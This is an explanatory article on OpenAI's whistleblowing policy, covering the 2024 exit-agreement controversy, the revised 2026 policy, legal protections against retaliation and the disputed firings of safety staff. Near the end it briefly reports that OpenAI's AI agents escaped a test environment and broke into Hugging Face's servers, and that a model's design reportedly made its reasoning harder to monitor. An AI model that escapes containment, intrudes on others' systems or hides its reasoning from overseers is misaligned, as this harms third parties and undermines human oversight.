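# OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy: what employees may report, to whom, and with what protection

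## How OpenAI came to publish the policy

In its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI tells its staff how to report misconduct and worries about AI safety, and promises not to punish them for reporting. The policy covers reports made inside the company and to government bodies. OpenAI first published it in October 2024 as a three-page document (the 2024 version) and replaced it on January 12, 2026 with a thirteen-page one (the 2026 version).

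Companies in many industries have a document like this, usually called a whistleblowing policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI firms, keeps a web page, *AI Companies*, that tracks what those firms have published. The page defines a whistleblowing policy as a formal framework for people who want to report wrongdoing or risks posed by the company. It sets out who may report and about what, who receives the report, how soon the reporter hears back, and what protection the company guarantees against retaliation, meaning adverse treatment for speaking up.

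That guarantee is the employer's own promise, and it may be hard to enforce in US courts. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that an internal policy creates an enforceable right only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract does not remove that right. American technology companies usually employ people "at will", so management can dismiss them for almost any reason.

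A right under a statute doesn't depend on what the company has written. The employee can enforce it in court or before an agency, though only for the kinds of report that the legislature chose to protect. The lawyers Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, pointed out that the most important law then protecting staff at frontier AI companies, California's general whistleblower statute, covered only reports of broken laws. (California has since added AI-specific provisions in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.)

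Under a confidentiality contract, by contrast, the employee owes the duty. On the web page announcing the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) reminded current and former employees that their agreements still forbid them to reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make legally protected disclosures. So an engineer who believes that colleagues skipped a safety test might have a company promise that covers an internal report, a statutory right to tell a regulator if skipping the test broke the law, and a contractual duty not to show test results to a newspaper. The policy's history is largely about these confidentiality contracts.

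### The exit agreements

OpenAI opened its Integrity Line, a 24-hour reporting channel that accepts anonymous reports, in April 2024 according to its announcement page, or in March according to a letter it sent to senators that July. Either way, the line opened before the scandal broke, so it was not a response to it.

That same April, Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI after two years of governance and safety work focused on forecasting. On May 11 he confirmed on the web forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement for departing staff, which forbade them to criticize the company. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he believed that refusing had cost him his vested equity, the stake he had already earned. The equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wanted to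 remain able to criticize OpenAI, though the confidentiality duty he had accepted on joining still limited what he could say.

On May 17 the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox. People who signed promised never to criticize OpenAI, and Bullock and Arnold note that this included criticism based on public facts. They also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, risked losing vested equity. The secrecy clause helps explain why the public learned so late of terms that OpenAI appears to have used since 2017. Those who had signed could not talk about the terms, and the person who disclosed them had refused to sign.

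Chief executive Sam Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. He apologized and said he had not known that the agreements allowed it. Vox then published evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved those provisions. In a memo to former employees, OpenAI said that it had never canceled vested units and never would, whether or not the person had signed an agreement. It dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing ones, unless OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them.

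It is unclear how many people that exception still binds. AIWI counts five who have publicly confirmed their release, while a LessWrong post put the number who may have signed above 500. The rest may have been released too, since most people have no reason to announce it. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise didn't change the law, so OpenAI or any competitor could propose similar terms again. They add that such terms can frighten people who don't want to be sued, even if a court would refuse to enforce them.

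On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter asking AI companies to adopt four principles on criticism and risk reporting. OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed, and cited its Integrity Line and its new Safety and Security Committee.

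### The complaint to the SEC and the letters from Congress

One or more anonymous whistleblowers then filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed it with a letter dated July 1, which became public on July 13. They invoked SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which bars companies from impeding people who want to tell the agency about possible securities violations, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains. The complaint challenged the wording of OpenAI's contracts, so it did not depend on whether the company had sued anyone or taken anyone's equity.

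Kohn's firm listed the terms in a press release, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, although the agreements contained securities violations.
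- Employees had to waive the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The waiver could cost employees a lot of money. According to Bullock and Arnold, the SEC awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion between the start of its program in 2012 and mid-2025. Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, to make the company notify past and present employees of the violations and of their right to report, and to fine it for each improper agreement.

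However, the rule protects only communication about securities violations. A worry about a dangerous model is covered only if it also involves securities law, for instance because the company misled investors about the danger. In a public statement reproduced in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, OpenAI answered that "our whistleblower policy protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted on the complaint.

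Within days, Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues wrote to Altman. In their July 22 letter (U.S. Senate, 2024), they asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked about less obvious forms of pressure, such as barring an employee from selling shares in the private sales that OpenAI arranges. OpenAI's supplier code of conduct required suppliers to ban retaliation and offer reporting channels, and the senators asked whether OpenAI did the same.

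Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31. He pledged that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees, except, as NDTV reported, in specific cases of mutual agreements. He also pointed to the Integrity Line and the employee handbook. He said the handbook prohibited retaliation and stated that employees could report to any government agency.

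Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to OpenAI asking for the revised agreements, details of any SEC investigations, and every request employees had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, including whether OpenAI had allowed it (Grassley, 2024). The last item was a way to test the complaint about prior consent, because a company that requires employees to ask permission should have records of their requests. Grassley's staff had already requested documents twice in July. OpenAI had not provided them when the Washington Post reported on the letter, in a story reprinted as Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). A spokesperson told the Post that OpenAI had voided the provisions "for all current and former employees" in May, and Altman posted much the same on X. Neither statement, as quoted,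 mentioned the exception for mutual agreements that Kwon had kept a day earlier.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked the most searching questions in their August 8 letter (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had penalized anyone who used it. They also asked which document governs if the employee handbook conflicts with an employment or severance agreement. The answer determines whether a promise in the handbook can protect someone whose contract requires silence. Neither published version of the Raising Concerns Policy contains a clause on which document governs.

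### Publication and revision

OpenAI therefore had a whistleblower policy by July 2024, when its spokespeople were citing one, but outsiders could not read it. AIWI's page on Kokotajlo gives both April and October 2024 as the publication date, and October is correct. Every page of the text that OpenAI (2024) released is marked "v.10.2024", and AIWI's later assessment of the policy also gives October. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* places the decision to publish a few months after the July dispute. If OpenAI had posted the policy in the spring, five senators would probably not have asked in July whether it had a non-retaliation policy. The April date probably comes from the Integrity Line, which opened that month.

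The 2024 version is short and informal, with no definitions section or country-specific terms. According to a footnote on the first page, it covers "OpenAI officers, employees, and extended workers". Extended workers are people such as contractors who work for OpenAI through another employer.

AIWI evaluated this text with outside experts in whistleblowing and employment law and sent its criticisms to OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy, so it's hard to tell how much the criticism shaped the result. In a preliminary review, AIWI judged that the 2026 version addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations at least in part. OpenAI also faced other pressures by then. California had passed its AI transparency act in September 2025, and Anthropic, a rival AI company, had published its own policy in December. The Information's report on the revision noted that OpenAI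 and Anthropic had both lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets.

OpenAI (2026) replaced the old text with one that looks much more like a legal document. Nine pages set out its scope, definitions and rules, and a four-page appendix adds terms for the European Union, India, Ireland, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The editing is a little rough. The table of contents lists a "Revision History" that the published copy lacks, and several entries in the appendix cite section numbers that don't match the main text, so a reader in India or South Korea has to find the right sections by title.

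The 2026 version applies to "OpenAI Personnel", defined as employees, agents, interns, members of the extended workforce and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". This definition is wider than the one in the 2024 footnote, though extended workers must take non-emergency concerns that don't involve OpenAI employees to their own employer first.

The policy's definition of OpenAI Personnel does not include former employees. They appear only in the appendix, in the terms for EU member states where OpenAI has 50 or more employees. Those terms protect former employees, job applicants, shareholders and several other groups where EU whistleblower law requires it. No such clause covers someone who has left the San Francisco office. The policy defines retaliation as adverse action against "you", meaning OpenAI Personnel, so former employees may not be protected even though it prohibits retaliation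 against "anyone who raises concerns in good faith". The confidentiality duty still applies to people after they leave. The controversy in 2024 began over the treatment of departing staff.

### Other companies

No other frontier AI company appears to have published a complete policy, though for most of them the latest evidence dates from January 2026. That month, AIWI wrote that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had yet to publish theirs. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reviews the text Anthropic released, which covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's transparency page, last updated on July 23, 2026, describes three internal reporting channels in a single paragraph. Google and Meta have public codes of conduct with no-retaliation clauses, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator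 Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found no public whistleblowing policy at either company, or at xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

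## What can be reported, and what happens to a report

In the 2026 version, OpenAI sorts reports into two categories, Misconduct and AI Safety Concerns. It investigates Misconduct but only reviews AI Safety Concerns.

### The two categories

Misconduct means conduct that breaks a law, a regulation or an OpenAI policy, or that endangers health and safety at work. OpenAI lists twelve kinds, including fraud, harassment, conflicts of interest and improper access to its systems. Interpersonal problems don't count unless they involve breaking a law or policy. OpenAI asks staff to report a concern even if they aren't sure it qualifies.

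The listed examples of Misconduct include things a whistleblower might do, such as leaking to the media or taking documents outside OpenAI's IT system, "unless protected by law". If an engineer copied test results to a home computer to support a complaint, a colleague could report the engineer for theft, and the outcome would depend on whistleblower law.

An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, even if no rule has been broken. The list of examples starts with noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for testing its models for severe risks and guarding against them. It also includes models that produce unsafe or misleading outputs, gaps in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), weak safeguards against known misuse, and risks that emerge with new capabilities.

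OpenAI asks staff to escalate such a concern when ordinary discussion isn't resolving it. It also asks people who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If they did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

The 2024 version had no such category. It listed "AI safety" among the things staff could report, but only for violations of law, regulation or company policy. OpenAI treated objections to its strategy, research plans or product launches as concerns about business decisions, and referred them to the teams responsible for the subject. So an employee who thought a lawful launch was dangerous could expect the objection to go to the people in charge of the launch.

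In a late 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said its policy explicitly covered credible safety concerns that involve no breach of a specific policy, including scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system. The 2024 version, then still in force, did not list such concerns. The 2026 version covers them but doesn't mention loss of control by name.

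The new wording is narrower in one respect. The 2024 version covered any violation of a company policy on AI safety, whereas the 2026 version lists only "intentional violations" of such policies as Misconduct, although a breach of law counts whatever the intent. The general definition still covers conduct that violates any OpenAI policy, so a careless breach of a safety policy might also qualify. OpenAI doesn't explain how the two passages fit together.

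OpenAI's policy is also weak on misleading outsiders about AI. The survey asked whether a company's policy explicitly covered misleading communications about AI capabilities to regulators, the public or outside evaluators. Anthropic and Google ticked that box in 2025, but OpenAI did not. OpenAI left it blank again in the answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). An employee could still report a false statement to a regulator as Misconduct if it broke the law, or as an AI Safety Concern if it could lead to harm.

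### Where to take a report

Staff can report Misconduct through whichever channel they prefer: their manager, Compliance, HR or Employee Relations, Legal, the global security investigators, the Integrity Line or, in some countries, a grievance committee. The 2024 version named only managers, HR, Legal and the Integrity Line. Compliance is the most important addition because it runs the Integrity Line, tracks each concern and coordinates the review.

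OpenAI prefers staff to raise AI Safety Concerns during normal research, product development and launch discussions, because judging these concerns takes a lot of context. But anyone can take a concern to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time, for instance if they feel uncomfortable raising it with their own team. OpenAI can exchange messages with an anonymous reporter through the Integrity Line, so investigators can ask follow-up questions without learning the reporter's identity.

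Neither list includes the board of directors, but OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in both surveys that its policy lets whistleblowers report to a board member or committee. Under the published text, the board's committees hear of a concern only if the people handling it pass it on.

### How OpenAI investigates Misconduct

OpenAI describes seven steps:

1. It aims to acknowledge the report within 2 business days.
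2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to a team. If the allegation is credible, the investigators usually come from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security, often working with HR. OpenAI may drop a report that is too vague, and may notify the board's Audit Committee of a serious one.
3. The investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved.
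4. The investigator or another appropriate team tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.
5. The investigator discusses the findings with partners such as HR, then agrees on the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager".
6. OpenAI tells the reporter when it has resolved the issue. Absent extenuating circumstances, it gives an update no later than 30 days after the initial report.
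7. In certain cases, including retaliation, discrimination and harassment, it may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closure to ask about further problems.

The 30-day limit applies to an update, and OpenAI sets no deadline for finishing the investigation. The final check is optional ("we may reach out"). Still, this is much more than staff had under the 2024 version, which gave no timeframes and said that only people who gave their name could receive feedback, at OpenAI's discretion.

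The manager's role in the fifth step could cause trouble when a report concerns a senior executive, though it makes sense in an ordinary harassment case, since managers impose discipline. It isn't clear who the appropriate manager for an executive would be, and the conflict check comes earlier, when OpenAI picks the investigating team. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing staff can investigate senior management and bring in outside experts without anyone's approval. That may well be true in practice, but the published policy contains no such rule.

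### How OpenAI reviews an AI Safety Concern

The review of an AI Safety Concern is shorter and looser. Compliance examines the concern with subject experts. They may conclude that it relates to a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making. Otherwise, they may escalate it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal group that advises on the risks of new models) or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

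OpenAI says the review is meant to find out whether "the right decision makers" are deciding, or have decided, with sufficient information, and that it isn't a formal investigation. So Compliance checks how colleagues reached a decision and doesn't have to judge whether the decision was safe. If leadership knew of a serious risk, heard the arguments and released the model anyway, Compliance could close the concern without finding fault, even if its own experts would have decided differently.

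There is a reasonable case for this design, because researchers at an AI company disagree about risk all the time and a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule a launch decision on technical grounds. The check can also catch cases where bad news never reached the people who needed it, but it does little for an employee who thinks the leaders themselves are reckless. OpenAI also keeps the old category of business decisions, but now applies it after Compliance reviews the objection. In 2024, it sent such objections straight to the responsible team.

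Escalating a concern doesn't guarantee a different result, because OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group's advice on it. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove this power.

The experts who help Compliance probably work for OpenAI. In answer to a question in both surveys about how its whistleblowing staff get technical expertise, OpenAI selected only the authority to consult internal AI experts under confidentiality safeguards. It did not select AI experts on the whistleblowing team or a budget to hire outside experts without management approval. An internal expert may have worked on the model a report concerns, yet OpenAI mentions a conflict check only for Misconduct.

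The response times for Misconduct reports don't apply to this track. OpenAI promises that Compliance will tell the reporter when the review has ended, but it doesn't commit to acknowledging the concern within 2 business days or giving an update within 30. In the 2026 survey, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it acknowledges reports within 7 days, the shortest period the questionnaire offered, and gives updates within 30. The published text supports that answer only for Misconduct reports.

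OpenAI has since added a separate process for bad behavior by models. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, describes how the company tracks, investigates and discloses such cases. OpenAI released it with six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months.

### An example: the missing test

Suppose an engineer learns on a Monday that OpenAI will launch a model in two weeks without running a test that the Preparedness Framework requires. She reports this anonymously through the Integrity Line.

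Suppose first that she has seen messages in which a product manager tells the team to skip the test and mark it as complete. That looks like an intentional violation of a policy on AI safety, so it is Misconduct. She should get an acknowledgment by Wednesday. OpenAI picks investigators with no stake in the launch. They collect the messages and launch records and interview the product manager and the testers. They then decide whether the product manager broke the policy, and agree on any discipline with a more senior manager. The engineer should have an update within 30 days, but by then the model may have been public for two weeks.

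Suppose instead that nobody hid anything. The testers ran out of time, and the launch team decided results from an earlier model were good enough. This is still noncompliance with the framework, but it looks more like an AI Safety Concern. Compliance asks an expert what the missing test would have measured, then finds out who approved the launch and whether they knew about the gap. If the approvers didn't know, Compliance can take the matter to the Safety Advisory Group, which might ask for the test. If they knew and accepted the earlier results, Compliance can close the concern because the right people made the decision. The engineer is told the review is over but may not learn much more.

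The facts might be less clear at first, and OpenAI doesn't explain who decides which track an ambiguous report follows. An engineer who wants a formal investigation therefore has good reason to include any evidence that colleagues left the test out on purpose or that the omission broke a law. OpenAI doesn't promise on either track to delay a launch while it looks into the report.

### Who learns the reporter's identity

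OpenAI promises to share the information in a report, including the names of those involved, with only a limited number of people on a "strict need-to-know basis". It says it cannot access metadata, such as an internet address, that could identify someone who reports anonymously through the Integrity Line. OpenAI may ask an anonymous reporter for more details or a meeting, but the reporter can refuse.

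This protects against technical tracing, but the contents of a report can also reveal who wrote it. If only four people knew about the missing test, their manager can narrow the reporter down to those four. The terms for the European Union address this more directly. Unless the law requires it, OpenAI may not share a reporter's identity, or any information from which others could deduce it, with anyone beyond authorized staff without the reporter's explicit consent. Where the law allows, OpenAI will also warn the reporter before disclosing it.

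Staff in San Francisco have no such consent rule, and they have also lost a protection. The 2024 version prohibited OpenAI personnel from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who reported anonymously through the Integrity Line. The 2026 version omits this sentence, although OpenAI promises to respect requests for anonymity when people raise AI Safety Concerns. A manager who compared writing styles to find the engineer would clearly have broken the 2024 policy. Under the 2026 version, someone would have to argue that the search was retaliation or broke some other rule. OpenAI hasn't explained the removal. It might be an oversight, or the rule might survive in an internal handbook.

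### What outside reviewers found

AIWI evaluated the 2024 version of the policy by comparing it with Transparency International's best-practice principles and the EU Whistleblowing Directive, and by checking OpenAI's claims against the answers the company gave the Future of Life Institute. The reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, a business ethics professor who led work on the international standard for whistleblowing systems; a San Francisco employment lawyer; and Ashley Gjøvik, a former Apple employee who faced retaliation after reporting internally.

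AIWI judged that the 2026 version at least partly met 8 of its recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. Those three led to the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for AI safety and the new response times. AIWI called the updated policy the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy at any frontier AI company, though AIWI had little to compare it with.

Several remaining gaps concern independence. AIWI couldn't tell how independent Compliance is of Legal, HR and the executives. That matters because company lawyers must act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's, as the National Whistleblower Center warns in a passage AIWI quotes. Only the EU terms designate Compliance as the "impartial function" for overseeing reports. AIWI also found no way to appeal an outcome, no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for someone who disagrees with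 the outcome, and no commitment to the monthly updates that California's TFAIA requires. It acknowledged that OpenAI may do some of these things without writing them down. AIWI promised a fuller evaluation of the 2026 version but doesn't appear to have published one by early December.

The Future of Life Institute reached similar conclusions by a different method. It scored policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items and gave OpenAI 5.4 overall, close to Anthropic (5.7) and Google (5.6). OpenAI scored 3 on whether reports go to an impartial recipient and 0 on appeals. The scores draw on both published texts and companies' own survey answers, which is how Google could score 5.6 without a public policy.

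OpenAI's overall score is a rough guide at best, because two of its individual scores seem to conflict with its policy. It got 0 for anonymous two-way communication, which the Integrity Line offers, and 10 for a separate channel for reports about senior executives, which the published policy doesn't include.

In its 2026 answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said its policy protects current employees, contractors, research partners, suppliers and people who assist whistleblowers, but it did not tick the box for former employees. It confirmed that the exception for mutual non-disparagement agreements still stands. It reported that people who retaliate face defined discipline, but did not select a documented procedure for investigating retaliation claims or specific remedies for victims. It also claimed "full" protection for disclosures outside the company. The question mentioned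 journalists as well as regulators, but OpenAI's explanatory note cited only the clause on government agencies.

OpenAI publishes no figures on its reporting system, so nobody outside the company can tell how well the system works. Neither version of the policy commits the company to releasing the kind of figures that Warren and Trahan requested in 2024. The Future of Life Institute scored all nine companies in its index zero on measuring how effective their reporting systems are. The institute notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish whistleblowing statistics every year.

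## What the ban on retaliation covers

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) "strictly prohibits" retaliation against anyone who raises concerns in good faith. How far this protects employees depends on how the policy defines its terms.

### The promise

The ban protects people who raise a concern, help someone else raise one, take part in an investigation or refuse to take part in misconduct. A separate clause protects good-faith reports to an outside authority, such as a regulator.

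The right to refuse applies only to misconduct. It protects an engineer who won't falsify a test result, but may not protect one who won't work on a lawful launch because she thinks the model is dangerous. OpenAI can't punish her for raising the concern, though it could presumably discipline her for not doing the work.

OpenAI defines retaliation as any adverse action against a person for using their rights under the policy, or any adverse action meant to discourage people from raising concerns. Its examples include trying to dismiss or demote someone, cutting their responsibilities, harassing them, and subtler treatment such as a pattern of isolating a person who spoke up. The examples leave out pay and equity, the company's main leverage in the 2024 exit agreements, but "any adverse action" is broad enough to include them.

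Good faith means a reasonable belief that Misconduct may have occurred or that an AI Safety Concern needs more attention. The reporter doesn't have to be right. OpenAI treats knowingly false or misleading reports as bad faith and doesn't protect them. Honest but careless reports don't clearly fit either definition. For example, an employee who misreads a chart that any colleague would have read correctly hasn't lied, but her belief may not have been reasonable.

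The 2024 version promised to protect good-faith concerns that proved unsubstantiated, but the 2026 version drops that promise. Staff who raise such concerns should still be protected in most cases, since a reasonable belief can turn out to be wrong. But they now have to infer this from a definition, and an investigator who finds nothing might decide that the belief was never reasonable.

People who retaliate face discipline, up to losing their job or contract. Retaliation also counts as Misconduct, so a victim can report it and get a formal investigation. OpenAI doesn't promise the victim anything further, such as reinstatement or back pay.

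### A poor review after a report

OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Without this exclusion, an employee who expected a bad review could block it by filing a report. But reviews and improvement plans are also an easy way for a manager to punish someone quietly.

Suppose the engineer who reported the missing safety test gets a poor review three weeks later, in which her manager calls her slow and hard to work with. If she reported anonymously and the manager never guessed it was her, the review can't be retaliation. If the manager did know, an investigator would want to compare the review with her earlier ones and with those of colleagues who work at a similar pace. Retaliation would seem more likely if her ratings dropped suddenly after years of good ones, and less likely if complaints about her predate the report.

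"Hard to work with" is the more difficult criticism. The manager may sincerely believe it because the employee reported the missing test. The feedback would then be honest but still punish her for reporting. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the exclusion covers such a review. The sensible reading is that it doesn't, since otherwise the ban wouldn't apply to a manager who sincerely resented the report.

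Mixed motives cause a similar problem. The engineer may really be slow, but her manager might have only spoken to her about it if she hadn't filed a report. The policy bans adverse action taken "because" of a report, but doesn't specify whether the report must be the only reason, the main reason or one of several. OpenAI's follow-up after an investigation is optional and may come too early to catch a bad review in the next cycle.

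### Who can enforce it

An employee who disagrees with the result of OpenAI's own investigation would have to find a legal claim.

AIWI doubts that OpenAI's policy gives employees an enforceable right against retaliation, given the at-will terms in most American technology contracts. It found no binding language in the policy and no warning to staff that the promise may be voluntary. OpenAI also doesn't rule out claiming attorney-client privilege over discussions of a report, which could keep useful evidence out of a retaliation case.

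California courts are a little more generous to employees than this suggests. In *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000), the state's Supreme Court accepted that written personnel policies can become implied terms of an employment contract, so an employee can sometimes sue over a broken promise. But the court also observed that most decisions don't let an implied promise override an at-will clause in a contract the employee has signed. AIWI is therefore probably right about anyone at OpenAI who signed such a clause, though someone with a differently worded contract might have a case.

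AIWI also cites research by Kohn and others, who found that people who reported internally brought over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Reporting through the company's own channels therefore doesn't guarantee protection from retaliation. The figure doesn't prove that internal reporting is more dangerous than going to a regulator, because most employees probably tell their employer first.

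### What the law adds

California's general whistleblower statute covers only reports of broken laws, so it can leave employees unprotected when they report serious dangers that break no law. Bullock and Arnold gave the example of a company that releases a model capable of devastating cyberattacks with safeguards its staff consider flimsy. Writing in mid-2025, they doubted that an employee fired for telling the government would have any legal recourse.

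The TFAIA, which took effect on January 1, 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not a recruiter or a salesperson who overhears something alarming. The Act doesn't cover contractors, although OpenAI's policy does.

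These employees can go to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague covered by the Act who can investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The company has violated the Act.

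Under the Act, a catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) criticize this high threshold in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, but they don't mention that the Act also protects employees who report violations of it. That protection may be easier to use. The Act requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the engineer's missing test could be a violation even if nobody was likely to die.

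An employee who sues under the Act has an advantage over one who relies on OpenAI's policy. She only has to show that her report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without her report. In the example of the poor review, OpenAI would have to show that the engineer's slow work would have earned her the same rating anyway. She can also ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, and recover her legal fees if she wins.

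AIWI found that OpenAI's policy meets the Act's core requirements, including an anonymous channel and a ban on retaliation. But the policy doesn't mention the annual notice of employees' rights or the quarterly reports to officers and directors that the Act requires. OpenAI opened its anonymous channel to everyone, which AIWI took as a hint that the company considers all its employees covered by the Act. Even if it does, a court would apply the Act's own definition of who is covered.

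#### Federal law

Federal securities law protects employees in fewer cases. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans retaliation against whistleblowers, but in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court limited that ban to people who have reported to the SEC. The ban did not cover Paul Somers, a vice president at a real estate company, because the company fired him after he told senior management about suspected securities violations but before he told the SEC.

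OpenAI "strongly" encourages staff to raise concerns internally, but under the ruling, Dodd-Frank does not protect an employee who tells only Compliance that the company misled investors. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal reports, though mainly at publicly traded companies.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be the first federal law written for the AI industry. Senator Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with a bipartisan group of senators. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if they don't identify a law that was broken. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Employees couldn't sign these rights away. Bullock and Arnold note that the bill would exclude reports to the media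 or watchdog groups, and probably reports of highly speculative harms.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, this time including contractors. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower section. None of these proposals had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August, and none appears to have passed by early December.

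### The disputed dismissals

Even with a good legal definition of retaliation, someone still has to prove why the company fired an employee. OpenAI had faced accusations of retaliation before the best-known case, in October 2026. It fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, but he says the company told him that, because of a memo he wrote about security, it fired him instead of giving him a warning, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounted in *OpenAI #8*.

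In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation.

The October case began in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two outside safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident. On September 1, The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly made its reasoning harder for humans to see.

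OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The company's security team called in three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. It dismissed all three on October 1.

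#### What the three say

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation, and he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He also wrote that the company told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but did not explain what he had said or when.

Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking and said he had never shared the company's intellectual property.

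Wang, a program manager on the safety team, said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting work, and IT hadn't removed it when she asked. She said she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.

On October 8, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information or doing anything wrong in their contact with METR. They asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, honor its commitment to outside auditors and protect open discussion. They also warned that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak.

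#### OpenAI's reply and its critics

OpenAI responded in a statement that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said in the same statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

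In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The memo shows that OpenAI's leaders wanted staff to know they supported the recommendations. It is weaker evidence about the dismissals, because a company can support outside auditing in principle and still resent the employees who push hardest for it.

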